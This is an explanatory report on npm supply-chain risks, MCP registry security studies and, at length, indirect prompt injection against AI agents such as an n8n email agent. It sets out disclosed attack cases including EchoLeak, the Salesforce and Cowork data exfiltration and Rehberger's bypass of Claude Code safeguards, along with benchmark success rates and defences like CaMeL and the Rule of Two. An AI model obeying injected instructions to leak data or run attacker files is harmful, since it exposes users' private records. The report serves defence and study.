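GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* describes the system that npm introduced in 2023 to connect packages to their source code on GitHub. Before that, a package's author supplied the GitHub link and npm did not verify it, so a reviewer could read harmless code on GitHub while npm delivered something else.

1. The author publishes through a supported build service such as GitHub Actions, which runs the project's build instructions on GitHub's machines.
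2. The service gives the job a short-lived identity token naming the repository and the file of instructions, called a workflow file (unrelated to n8n's workflows).
3. The job creates a signing key for one use. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that job.
4. The job signs a statement containing the package's fingerprint, the repository, the exact version of the source and the workflow file. It then deletes the key.
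5. Sigstore records the statement in a public log that reveals later tampering. npm checks the signature and the identity before it accepts the package.

A user can click the green tick to see the details, or run an npm command that checks the signatures of every installed package. The author never holds a permanent signing key that someone could steal.

GitHub designed this to counter the hijacks it was seeing at the time, in which attackers seldom changed a project's source code and more often used stolen credentials to publish a package directly. Someone who publishes from their own computer can't produce a statement naming the project's build, so a missing tick on a project that normally has one is a useful warning to users who check for it.

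n8n also recommends trusted publishing, a related npm feature. The author tells npm to accept new versions from one workflow in one repository, and no longer needs a long-lived publishing token, which is what the Shai-Hulud worm stole from developers. Authors can still choose to use a token.

### Two harmful releases with valid provenance

On 28 August 2026 an outsider published ten harmful versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, a code-generating tool with about 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* notes that the attacker stole no npm credentials. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that all ten versions had valid provenance.

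The weakness was in the project's own release process. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, explains that anyone could start a release by commenting on a proposed code change, because the workflow didn't check whether the commenter had a role in the project. It fetched the outsider's proposed code, ran it, and published with the project's identity. Eight of the ten versions appeared within about 20 minutes, and the other two were test releases.

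The harmful versions searched for credentials when someone installed them. *Mini Shai-Hulud worm hits openapi-react-query-codegen* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the malware could also republish itself on three registries. Wiz (2026) estimates that the versions were available for about three hours.

GitHub labels a run that starts from a comment with the latest commit on the project's main branch, regardless of what code the run then fetches. The signed statements therefore probably pointed to the maintainers' legitimate source. If so, the provenance misidentified the source code used in the build, which is what provenance is best at establishing, even though every signature was genuine. npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells users that they can "validate that an authorized user published a package", but here the only authorised party was a workflow that anyone could direct.

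A much cruder check, comparing package sizes between versions, would have helped. One package grew from 41,621 bytes to 5,658,449, about 136 times its earlier size, with no new feature to explain the increase.

The September case involved an MCP server, `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports, from CloudSEK's research, that someone used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September. They changed the release workflow to run on any change to the main branch, then made it publish without human involvement. Their first harmful version was broken. The next, 0.2.21, was the latest version for almost 36 minutes and contained GHAPPIER, a program that fetches more malware and eventually gives the attacker remote control.

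This time the provenance accurately named the attacker's own change, and the record is still in Sigstore's public log, so investigators could trace the package to its source. CloudSEK wrote that provenance attests "where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest". GHAPPIER ran when someone started the MCP server rather than during installation, so npm 12's block on installation scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

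Neither project was unusually exposed. The security research team Unit 42 reported that on 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish at least 32 harmful packages, again with valid provenance. Together, the packages averaged about 80,000 downloads a week.

Despite these cases, provenance still exposes direct uploads made with a stolen token, and it gives n8n's reviewers better reason to think that npm will deliver the same code they read on GitHub. But trusted publishing moves the decision about what to publish from the npm account to the repository, so an n8n node author's GitHub account and workflow file now need the protection that the npm password used to need. If the node is verified, n8n's approval of individual versions gives users some further protection.

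### How other marketplaces compare

Other catalogues focus on different checks. The table lists the main ones from the operators' own publishing rules as of early 2026, except for Make's community apps, whose description dates from 2023.

| Catalogue | Who can publish | What the operator checks | What remains unchecked or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapier | Someone from the company behind the service | Automated checks, then tests of the working integration | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger |
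| Make, community apps | Partners and trained users | A business review | The source code |
| Power Platform | The service's owner or an independent publisher | Microsoft validates and tests the connector's definition | What the outside service does with the data |
| Dify | Anyone, through a public proposal on GitHub | Dify reviews the plugin and signs approved ones | How closely the reviewer reads the code |
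| Official MCP Registry | Anyone who proves control of a GitHub account or web domain | Ownership of the name and the linked package | The code |
| Anthropic's connector directory | Developers who apply | Anthropic tests the tools against its policies | Code on the operator's server |
| OpenAI's app directory | Developers who verify their identity | OpenAI tests the app, its tool labels and the data it requests | Code on the operator's server |

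Zapier has the strictest rule about who may publish, which would exclude the courier node written by a stranger. The official MCP Registry focuses on names and leaves scanning to the package registries and to other catalogues that reuse its data. Dify is stricter than most at installation, because a self-hosted copy rejects unsigned plugins unless the administrator changes a setting.

When a connector runs on someone else's server, reviewers mostly test what they can see from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask developers to label their tools, for instance as read-only or able to delete data. The labels help a person decide when to require confirmation, but the developer writes them. Testing `postmark-mcp` from outside would have shown an email arriving and a success message, but not the hidden copy.

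Proof of ownership also provides little information about where a server is hosted. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found that 4.2% of MCP servers with more than one version had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same registry identity.

### Google's review of apps that read Gmail

The company that holds the data can also review who gets it. Google classifies the Gmail scopes for reading or changing mail as "restricted" and the send-only scope as "sensitive". To get restricted scopes, the developer of a public app must identify themselves, publish a privacy policy and justify each scope. If the app stores the mail on its own servers or transmits it through them, an approved assessor must also test the app's security regularly. Google's review directly checks whether an app's access fits its purpose, which most marketplaces barely do.

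The shop's owner will probably never encounter this review. People who host n8n themselves normally register their own OAuth client with Google, which gives them the client ID and secret that the shop entered for Gmail. Google then treats the shop as the developer. It exempts from review apps for personal use by fewer than 100 people, and apps that only one organisation's Google Workspace accounts can use. Outside such a workspace, the owner sees a warning that the app is unverified and clicks past it. Google learns nothing about the courier node, which runs inside the app that the owner has just approved.

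n8n Cloud customers can instead sign in through n8n's own OAuth client, which Google can hold to its rules for public apps. Even then the review concerns n8n as a whole. It doesn't cover each node to which n8n later hands a token.

### What open catalogues let through

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 listings of MCP servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Four of the registries are indexes that mostly link to code on GitHub, and the other two, npm and Smithery, host server files themselves. The researchers tested whether the indexes' links still worked, then downloaded the code and searched it for dangerous flaws with Semgrep, a program that looks for known patterns. They counted a server as vulnerable if the flaw was in, or connected to, one of the tools it offers to a model.

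| Registry | Vulnerable servers | Links to deleted accounts anyone could register | Links to renamed accounts anyone could register |
|---|---|---|---|
| mcp.so | 377 | 111 | 98 |
| MCP Market | 148 | 95 | 50 |
| MCP Store | 151 | 5 | 155 |
| Pulse MCP | 157 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 833 | 212 | 304 |

The right-hand columns show how a catalogue's record of who publishes a server can become outdated. When a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, the old name may become available while the registry still lists it. Anyone who then registers the name can put new code behind a listing that looks unchanged. The researchers counted 516 cases where this was possible, but did not find that anyone had done it.

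The researchers also searched 5,659 configuration examples on mcp.so and found nine GitHub tokens that server owners had pasted in by mistake. Five still worked in July 2025. A stranger could have used one of them to alter the owner's public code. When the researchers repeated the search later, only one token remained, and it had expired.

Li and Gao manually checked 41 of the 833 servers reported as vulnerable and confirmed 37, so about one in ten may be a false alarm. The total adds up the four registries' counts, and the same server can appear in several registries, so the number of distinct servers is probably lower. The flaws are coding mistakes, such as running a model's input as a program. An attacker could exploit them, but they don't show that the developer intended harm.

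To find deliberate manipulation, the researchers searched tool descriptions for phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions and for labels meant to attract its attention. They flagged 18 servers. Most were demonstrations, including one project that teaches security with deliberately vulnerable servers, and five had tool descriptions that could make a program call the wrong tool. The researchers didn't identify any of the 18 as a real attack. But they searched for a list of expected words, so they could have missed an attacker who phrased the instruction differently.

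Kraishan's census a year later covered the official MCP Registry, which then had 21,643 servers. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for eight kinds of weakness. The scanner reported serious problems in 11.14% of the scanned servers. Kraishan then checked 414 findings by hand and, after correcting for errors, lowered the estimate to about 7.6%, or roughly 1,100 servers. The most common weakness was accepting network connections without checking who is connecting.

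Both studies analyzed code, while *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live servers on the internet in July 2026. Over four rounds, Padilla gathered candidate addresses from 11 sources, including registries and internet scanners, and identified 640 MCP servers by sending each address a standard opening message. A program then tested 414 of them, and Padilla manually verified the serious findings, which left 68 reportable vulnerabilities. One server inserted search text directly into its database commands, which let a stranger retrieve records they should not have seen.

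Padilla found that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, though some of these used API keys or other tokens. In the one round that recorded it, 106 of 464 servers (23%) exposed tools without requiring any credential. Padilla tested only servers that a stranger could reach without logging in and left out those that rejected the opening message, so the sample leans towards open servers and the 91.8% doesn't represent MCP servers in general. A local server on the shop's machine would not have been in the study.

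Padilla also counted 687 tools whose names or descriptions suggested that they could run system commands, all without access controls. The count relies partly on what developers wrote about their tools, and Padilla sent only harmless test commands. Between the last two rounds, three days apart, 193 of the 464 servers disappeared, so a catalogue that reviewed each server only once would have reviewed many that were gone days later.

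These three studies mostly found carelessness. Theft was a much larger problem on ClawHub, the public catalogue of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Skills are folders of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. In February, Koi examined 2,857 skills and judged 341 (12%) malicious. It traced 335 of them to a single campaign, which instructed users to install malware presented as a prerequisite.

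Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another catalogue in the same month, and confirmed malicious content in 76, or about 2%. The two companies used different samples and methods, and one campaign with hundreds of near-copies can greatly change a percentage. Neither figure measures the chance that a typical user would have installed a malicious skill, because popular skills get far more downloads than obscure ones.

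OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, scan new skills. OpenClaw acknowledged that these scans can miss harmful instructions written in plain language. n8n's linter would have the same limitation because it was built to check code.

### Who should do the vetting

Node-RED expects users to accept the risk of installing contributed nodes. A respondent in the forum thread *On the safety of installing contributed nodes* summed this up as "buyer beware". The respondent explained that the project doesn't vet its catalogue because review would take a lot of time and would probably have to be a paid service, especially if the project became liable for what it approved. The project does block or remove nodes after users report a problem.

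This is a reasonable account of the costs for a free project, and it avoids giving users a badge that means less than they think. It works best when users can judge code or limit the damage themselves. The shop's owner chose a low-code platform partly to avoid reading code, and would have been unlikely to understand `mailreader` even after opening it.

Registries are better placed to check every package, because every package passes through them. npm can verify provenance, scan uploads and remove malware for everyone at once. Padilla wants MCP registries to display whether a server requires a login, and hosting companies to warn developers who expose tools that run commands. But registry operators have little information about what each package is for. Reading environment variables is normal for many npm packages, so only n8n has a reason to forbid it in a courier node.

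The best argument for giving platforms the main responsibility is that a platform such as n8n knows what its nodes should need, decides what they can reach, and controls how they are installed. One careful review also serves every customer. But platforms have commercial reasons to want a large catalogue and, as n8n's rule about paid features shows, to exclude some safe nodes. A platform that runs reviewed code in the same environment as the encryption key also relies on its reviewers never to miss anything.

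The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to exercise due diligence when they build in third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that the components don't compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component. Duties to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other obligations apply from 11 December 2027.

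The Act generally does not cover volunteers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose, so the courier node's author may have no duties under it. The shop has no manufacturer's duties because it only uses the software. A purely online service such as Zapier may also fall largely outside the Act, which covers products and the remote processing they depend on.

n8n sells licences for software that customers run themselves, and would probably count as a manufacturer. It would then owe due diligence for the packages it builds into n8n. An unverified node that the owner adds later is harder to call a component that n8n has built in. Verified nodes are somewhere between the two, because n8n chooses them and offers them inside its own product but leaves the installation to the customer.

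## Prompt injection through integrations that work as intended

n8n could review every line of the shop's courier node and rightly approve it, and a stranger's email could still make the shop's agent send out other customers' addresses. The email would contain instructions, and the model would carry them out with the tools the owner had attached. Every node would be working as its author intended.

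This is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to an AI system writes something that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A job applicant hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. Jailbreaking is a separate problem, in which the person using a model writes prompts that get it to break its own rules.

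The attack works because a language model receives the owner's instructions, the customer's email, and the tools' descriptions and results as one run of text, and predicts what should come next. Older software has a similar weakness called SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the typed text apart so that the database never runs the text. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because nothing inside the model separates data from instructions.

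An email containing a prompt injection gives an attacker less access than a malicious node, which could take all four of the shop's credentials. The model never receives the credentials, so no email can make it reveal them, and the attacker can do only what the agent's three tools allow. But the email is much easier to deliver, because anyone can write to a support address, whereas an attacker with a malicious node has to persuade the owner to install it.

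There is also no faulty line of code to correct afterwards, because a model that obeys a customer's email is using the same ability that lets it obey the owner. By contrast, *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, describes a flaw in a program called `mcp-remote` that let a hostile server run commands on a user's computer. That was an ordinary programming mistake, which a corrected release can remove.

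### How hostile text reaches the model

Email is the most direct route into the shop's workflow, but an attacker could use any text that an outsider can write and the model later reads. A customer could type instructions for the model into the delivery notes on the shop's website. The website would save them in the customer database, where they would stay until the agent looked up that customer's order, perhaps weeks later. This could happen even if the developers of the Gmail, Postgres and courier nodes were all honest.

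Prompt injection can also come through tool descriptions, which the operator of an MCP server writes and the model reads. A dishonest operator could add a rule about the customer database to the description of a parcel-tracking tool, and the model might follow that rule without ever calling the tool. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP does not check this text and that most monitoring systems do not show it. The descriptions of a tool's individual inputs can also carry instructions.

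An attack through a description normally requires a dishonest author or someone who has taken over an honest author's account, but honest authors can cause a milder version by accident. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) lists several recurring developer mistakes, including writing descriptions that contain standing instructions, such as always sending results to a particular place.

There is little public evidence of such attacks outside laboratories. Li and Gao searched MCP catalogues and found none. Shen and colleagues cite user reports of hostile descriptions in two MCP catalogues, Smithery and Glama.

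Tool results can also carry instructions. When the agent looks up a parcel, the courier node might return a status, a driver's comment and a note from the recipient. A dishonest node author could put anything in that text, and even an honest author's node could pass on a hostile note if the courier lets strangers write one.

On self-hosted n8n, a malicious node author has little need for prompt injection, because the node's code can already open the credential store. Prompt injection is more useful to the operator of a remote MCP server. The operator's code cannot reach the shop's database, but the model can, and an instruction placed in a parcel status might get the model to fetch customer records and pass them to the operator. The operator could also return clean results to a reviewer and malicious ones to a chosen customer.

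### Willison's three conditions

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, offers a simple test for when an agent is in danger. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written
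- a way to send data out

The argument rests on the claims that models follow instructions from any source and that nobody knows how to prevent this every time. If both are true, an attacker who can reach the model can use whatever the model can use, so the owner's only dependable protection is to remove one of the three conditions. Willison warns that MCP makes it easy to combine all three by accident, because users mix tools from different sources and no single vendor sees the whole set.

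The shop's agent meets all three conditions. Its database tool can search every customer's orders. It reads emails from strangers. Its reply tool sends messages, and the model fills in both the recipient and the text.

Restricting the agent to replying only to the sender does not protect customer data by itself, because the sender may be the attacker. Someone could email from their own address, get the model to look up another customer, and receive that customer's details in the reply.

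The shop could instead limit the private data. The workflow would look up only the orders that belong to the sender's address, without letting the model choose which, and send the reply to that same address. The model could still obey a hostile email, but an attacker writing from their own address would get only their own orders, and if they forged a customer's address, the reply would go to the real customer.

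The test covers only theft. An agent with no private data can still do damage if it can change records, issue refunds or send messages in the shop's name. In January 2024 the delivery company DPD lost no data, but it switched off its customer-service bot after customers found that it would swear at their request, a case Willison quotes from *The Economist*. The shop's database login can change records, so if the database tool lets the model write its own commands, a hostile email could make the model alter orders without sending anything out.

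Others might say that the test rules out too much, since almost any useful email assistant reads private messages, receives mail from strangers and writes replies. *The Economist* argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who built in extra strength because they could not trust their iron. Willison agrees that models are unpredictable but thinks the comparison fails for security, because an attacker, unlike a flaw in iron, will search for the 1% of cases in which a 99% effective defence fails.

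That answer is persuasive when the attacker can try often and has much to gain. It is weaker for an agent that can reveal only whether a parcel has left the depot. An agent that meets the three conditions can leak data, but its owner still has to work out which data, and how much harm the leak would do.

Willison considers the third condition, a way to send data out, the easiest of the three to remove, but several cases on Willison's blog show companies trying to remove it and missing a gap. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only a short list of web domains. The list included Anthropic's own service for developers, and researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that a hostile text could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. Google's programming tool Antigravity had a similar list, which included a public site that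 anyone can use to record incoming requests.

### Four disclosed cases

The security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, the best-known attack by email, in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's mail and documents. An outsider sent an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with other material, follow the instructions and put company data in the address of an image. The employee's software then requested the image, which sent the data to the attacker.

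The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, emphasises that the theft required no action from the victim. The victim did have to use Copilot, but did not have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

The shop's workflow resembles EchoLeak in that a stranger's email reaches a model with access to private records. It is more exposed in one way, because the shop's agent processes every message as it arrives, while Copilot had to select the hostile email from a whole mailbox. The shop's agent can also send mail, so an attacker would not need the image trick.

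A case from the same period involved GitHub's official MCP server, whose publisher was honest and whose tools worked as advertised. According to Willison, the server could read issues (public comments and bug reports) filed by an attacker, open the user's private code, and create pull requests (proposed code changes that others may be able to see). This one server therefore met all three conditions. Shen and colleagues describe the hostile text as a file in a public repository instead of an issue, but the attack is otherwise the same. A user who checked the server's publisher, source and code before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

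An attack like the one in the delivery-notes example worked on Salesforce's customer-management software. Companies can put a Salesforce form on their websites, and each completed form becomes a record of a possible customer. Researchers at Noma Security submitted a form containing instructions, which took effect when an employee later asked Salesforce's AI agent about that record. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but one domain on its list had expired, so the researchers registered it and received customer data there. Willison reported in September 2025 that Salesforce had corrected the list and added a check on outgoing links.

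Microsoft had another related problem in May 2026. Its agent Copilot Cowork could send email without approval, but only to the user's own inbox. The messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening such a message could send an attacker links to the user's files. An agent that only writes drafts for staff to check could leak data in the same way if the mail program loads images in drafts.

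Researchers found and reported all four flaws. The cases show that the attacks were possible against products from large companies, but not how often criminals have used them. Willison notes that vendors fixed most such flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The owner of a self-built workflow has no vendor to do this for their combination of tools.

Fewer studies cover low-code platforms. In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that text from outsiders could hijack agents in 4,174 GitHub Actions workflows and eight n8n templates. They notified the affected companies.

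### Testing tool descriptions and dishonest servers

MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, measures how often models follow hostile instructions in tool descriptions. It uses 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and contains 1,312 test cases, each with a description written to make the model misuse another, legitimate tool. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable and followed the hostile instructions in 72.8% of cases. Even the model that refused most often did so in fewer than 3% of cases.

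More capable models often did worse in MCPTox, apparently because they were better at following instructions. All 20 models tested are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how an agent built in late 2026 would perform. But the finding still helps explain why resistance to prompt injection won't necessarily improve as models become more capable.

Hao and Tan compare hostile descriptions with other routes. They set up three workflows, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, and ran 2,579 tests on four models. A program checked the record of tool calls to see whether private data had reached the attacker or the agent had taken a forbidden action. This is more reliable than using the agent's own account, which may be incomplete or wrong.

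| Route | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Hostile tool descriptions | 22.6% |
| A dishonest MCP server | 34.5% |
| Instructions hidden in an image | 38.7% |
| All tests | 31.9% |

Attacks through a dishonest server succeeded more often than those that used only a hostile description, perhaps because the server could also return hostile results while the agent was working. Attacks through images succeeded most often, so a shop that asks customers for photographs of damaged parcels would be wrong to filter only the text of their emails. Hao and Tan built the workflows they tested, so their percentages can be used to compare attack routes but not to estimate the danger to a typical business.

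Several of the listed weaknesses can occur even when the integration's author is honest. One is an input, such as a message's recipient, that should be restricted but accepts any text. The shop's reply tool has this weakness.

### One model, five results

Some system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe how they tested a new model, now include rates of successful prompt injection. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 show how much these rates depend on the test.

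The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes two figures from the model's system card. Attacks failed in all 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers who could try 15 times succeeded in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. (Gray Swan also ran a large public competition in such attacks, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the UK and the US.)

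Anthropic then commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its programming agent, in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces most requests for the user's permission. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Willison reports that none of the 720 attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or two related models.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger soon got past the same safeguards. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports success rates of roughly 60% to 80% on a small number of attempts. Rehberger's website contained no harmful request. When the agent tried to summarise a page, the site put ordinary-looking obstacles in its way, and in trying to get round them, the agent ran a file that Rehberger had supplied.

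The fifth figure comes from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark with results from November 2026. It takes professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, from an existing collection and adds attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor has found in real products.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Code in auto mode, 720 attempts | 0% |
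| Gray Swan benchmark, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| PromptArmor's office tasks | 10.0% |
| Rehberger's attack on Claude Code | About 60–80%, small sample |

These results can all be correct. The two zeros come from fixed sets of attacks on Anthropic's own products, which add safeguards around the model. Rehberger designed one attack for one target and kept what worked. That result shows the target could be breached, but it doesn't measure how often an average attack would succeed. The shop's agent node sends messages to a commercial model without Claude Code's extra checks, so PromptArmor's 10.0% is probably more relevant to it than either zero. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding problems, but its test is the only one of the five built around general office work.

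Repeated attempts also make an attack much more likely to succeed. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The lower actual rates suggest that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, so further attempts eventually stop helping, but the success rate still nearly doubles between ten attempts and a hundred.

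An attacker can easily send the shop a hundred emails. The agent answers each one, so the attacker can see which wording comes closest to working. Repeated attempts leave evidence, and David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still testing attacks.

A model's resistance to prompt injection depends partly on the environment it runs in. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on.

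Newer results from other companies are better, but some attacks still succeed. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, according to Cross. The figure was 99.99% for direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile instruction. The model was therefore far weaker against instructions in the text it processes, such as email sent to a support mailbox. According to a review of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, resistance to indirect injection improved again.

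In PromptArmor's test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result, 2.4%. GPT-6 Astra had 7.6%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 both had 10.0%. The margins of error are wide (2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2), so small differences between leading models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

The gap between leading and cheaper models is much clearer. Attacks succeeded in 31.4% of cases against Moonshot's Kimi K3 and in 50.0% against its newer Kimi K3.1 Pro. An owner who switches to a cheaper model, or updates to the latest version, may therefore change the workflow's security without editing any of its nodes.

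### Filters

The model's provider trains it to resist injection, so this defense requires no work from the workflow's owner. A filter is a separate program that checks text for injections before it reaches the model. The simplest filters search for suspicious phrases. David C advises against relying on them, because an attacker can express the same instruction in endless ways. More advanced filters use another language model to judge the text, so an attacker has to fool that model too.

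Vendors often advertise that a filter catches 95% of attacks. Willison calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. If someone sends the shop a hundred hostile emails, such a filter lets about five through. The model may resist those five, so a filter and a well-trained model together are better than either alone. But their combined failure rate isn't simply the product of their separate failure rates, because the emails that pass the filter are likely to be the most cleverly written.

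Published defences have done badly against attackers who study them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

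A filter can also mark outside text as data before it reaches the model. David C notes that Microsoft found this makes injection harder, and that even simple labels around the text can help. This marking is easy to add to a workflow, but the model still processes everything as one sequence, and the labels may have no effect.

Claude Code's auto mode checks what the agent is about to do. In a study by Anthropic, it would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Willison doubts that it could catch a hostile package with instructions for the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup step. The command would look like thousands of legitimate ones, and the harm would be in the package it fetches. An injected agent could therefore install a malicious package that a careful owner would have avoided.

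### Designs that keep outside text from choosing actions

Some researchers now try to limit what hostile text can cause rather than make models recognise it. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. The other extracts information from the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against rules such as who may receive the data.

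If a user asked CaMeL to find a colleague's address in an email and send that colleague a document, hostile text in the email could not add a step or choose a different tool. It could still supply a false address, so CaMeL tracks where data came from and can refuse to send a private document to an address taken from an untrusted email.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. Someone has to write its rules, and if they are too strict, CaMeL will keep asking the user for permission. It also does not stop a hostile document from causing a false summary, because summarizing requires no forbidden action.

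CaMeL is an awkward fit for the shop because it separates a trusted user's request from untrusted data, and in the shop the request is a stranger's email. The owner would have to write the program of steps in advance, and a low-code workflow with fixed connections is already such a program.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, including some of CaMeL's creators, described six simpler designs in 2025. All six are meant to prevent untrusted text that a model has read from triggering any action with serious consequences. In one design, the model only picks from a list of approved actions. In another, it settles its plan before it reads any outside data. A third gives untrusted documents one at a time to isolated models, so that a malicious document can corrupt only its own result.

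The shop could have a model sort each email into "where is my order", "returns" or "other". The workflow would then look up the sender's own orders and fill in a standard answer, and staff would deal with everything else. A hostile email could at most make the model put it in the wrong category. The shop would lose the flexible replies that made an agent attractive, although many customers who ask about a parcel only want to know where it is.

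David C recommends a similar principle, which came out of a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes something from a person, its privileges should drop to that person's own. For example, an agent reading a customer's email could see and change only what that customer could on the shop's website.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, turns Willison's conditions into a rule for developers. An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision. The third property covers damage as well as theft, which addresses the main objection to Willison's version.

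However, an agent with only two of Meta's properties can still be dangerous. For example, an attacker could deface public web pages through an agent that reads strangers' messages and edits those pages, even if it has no private data. The shop's agent has all three properties, so Meta's rule would require a person to supervise it. But only 2.78% of the n8n templates in Tang and colleagues' study had an approval step on any path to an outside action.

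Products released in 2026 have adopted parts of this approach. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became widely available in June, restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI says injections can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison praises the mode because fixed rules enforce it rather than a model's judgment, but he adds that its existence implies weaker protection in ChatGPT's normal settings. OpenAI's security chief said the mode is useful for people at higher risk but removes some functions.

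Fixed rules can also have gaps. Claude's tool for reading web pages could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used the last of these to build a site where the agent's choice of links spelled out the user's name and revealed their home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links. This kind of fault is easier to fix than a model's susceptibility to deception, because the company could identify and remove the rule responsible.

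Tool developers can add fixed checks too. Hao and Tan changed their own test servers so that, for example, a tool would refuse an unapproved destination even if the model requested it. The number of weaknesses their checker found then fell from 27 to 16, and in one traced case the new version blocked an attacker's address that had come from an image. Because the checker counts weaknesses in the tools, the drop does not show how many fewer attacks would succeed.

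### Will better models solve the problem?

In an NCSC article, David C gives the best-known argument that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can normally fix such a program by making it check whose request it is handling. A language model cannot do this reliably because it processes the user's request and the injected instructions as the same kind of text. David C therefore advises against using language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

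OpenAI said much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Staff at Anthropic have been more optimistic. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". A colleague, Thariq Shihipar, suggested that Anthropic should have titled its report on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta".

Some newer models resist prompt injection better than their predecessors. A third of PromptArmor's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 7.6% against the later GPT-6 Astra. The success rate against xAI's Grok fell from 91.4% with version 4.5 to 33.3% with version 4.7.

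They could also object that the NCSC's argument shows only that a model cannot guarantee resistance, not that attacks must succeed often. A human assistant at the shop also reads instructions and customers' messages as the same kind of text, and can sometimes be fooled by a skilled fraudster. Shops still employ assistants, but limit what each can do alone. If a model became harder to fool than a careful employee, an owner might reasonably accept the risk. David C also writes about current models, so the argument would not apply to a future design that did separate instructions from data.

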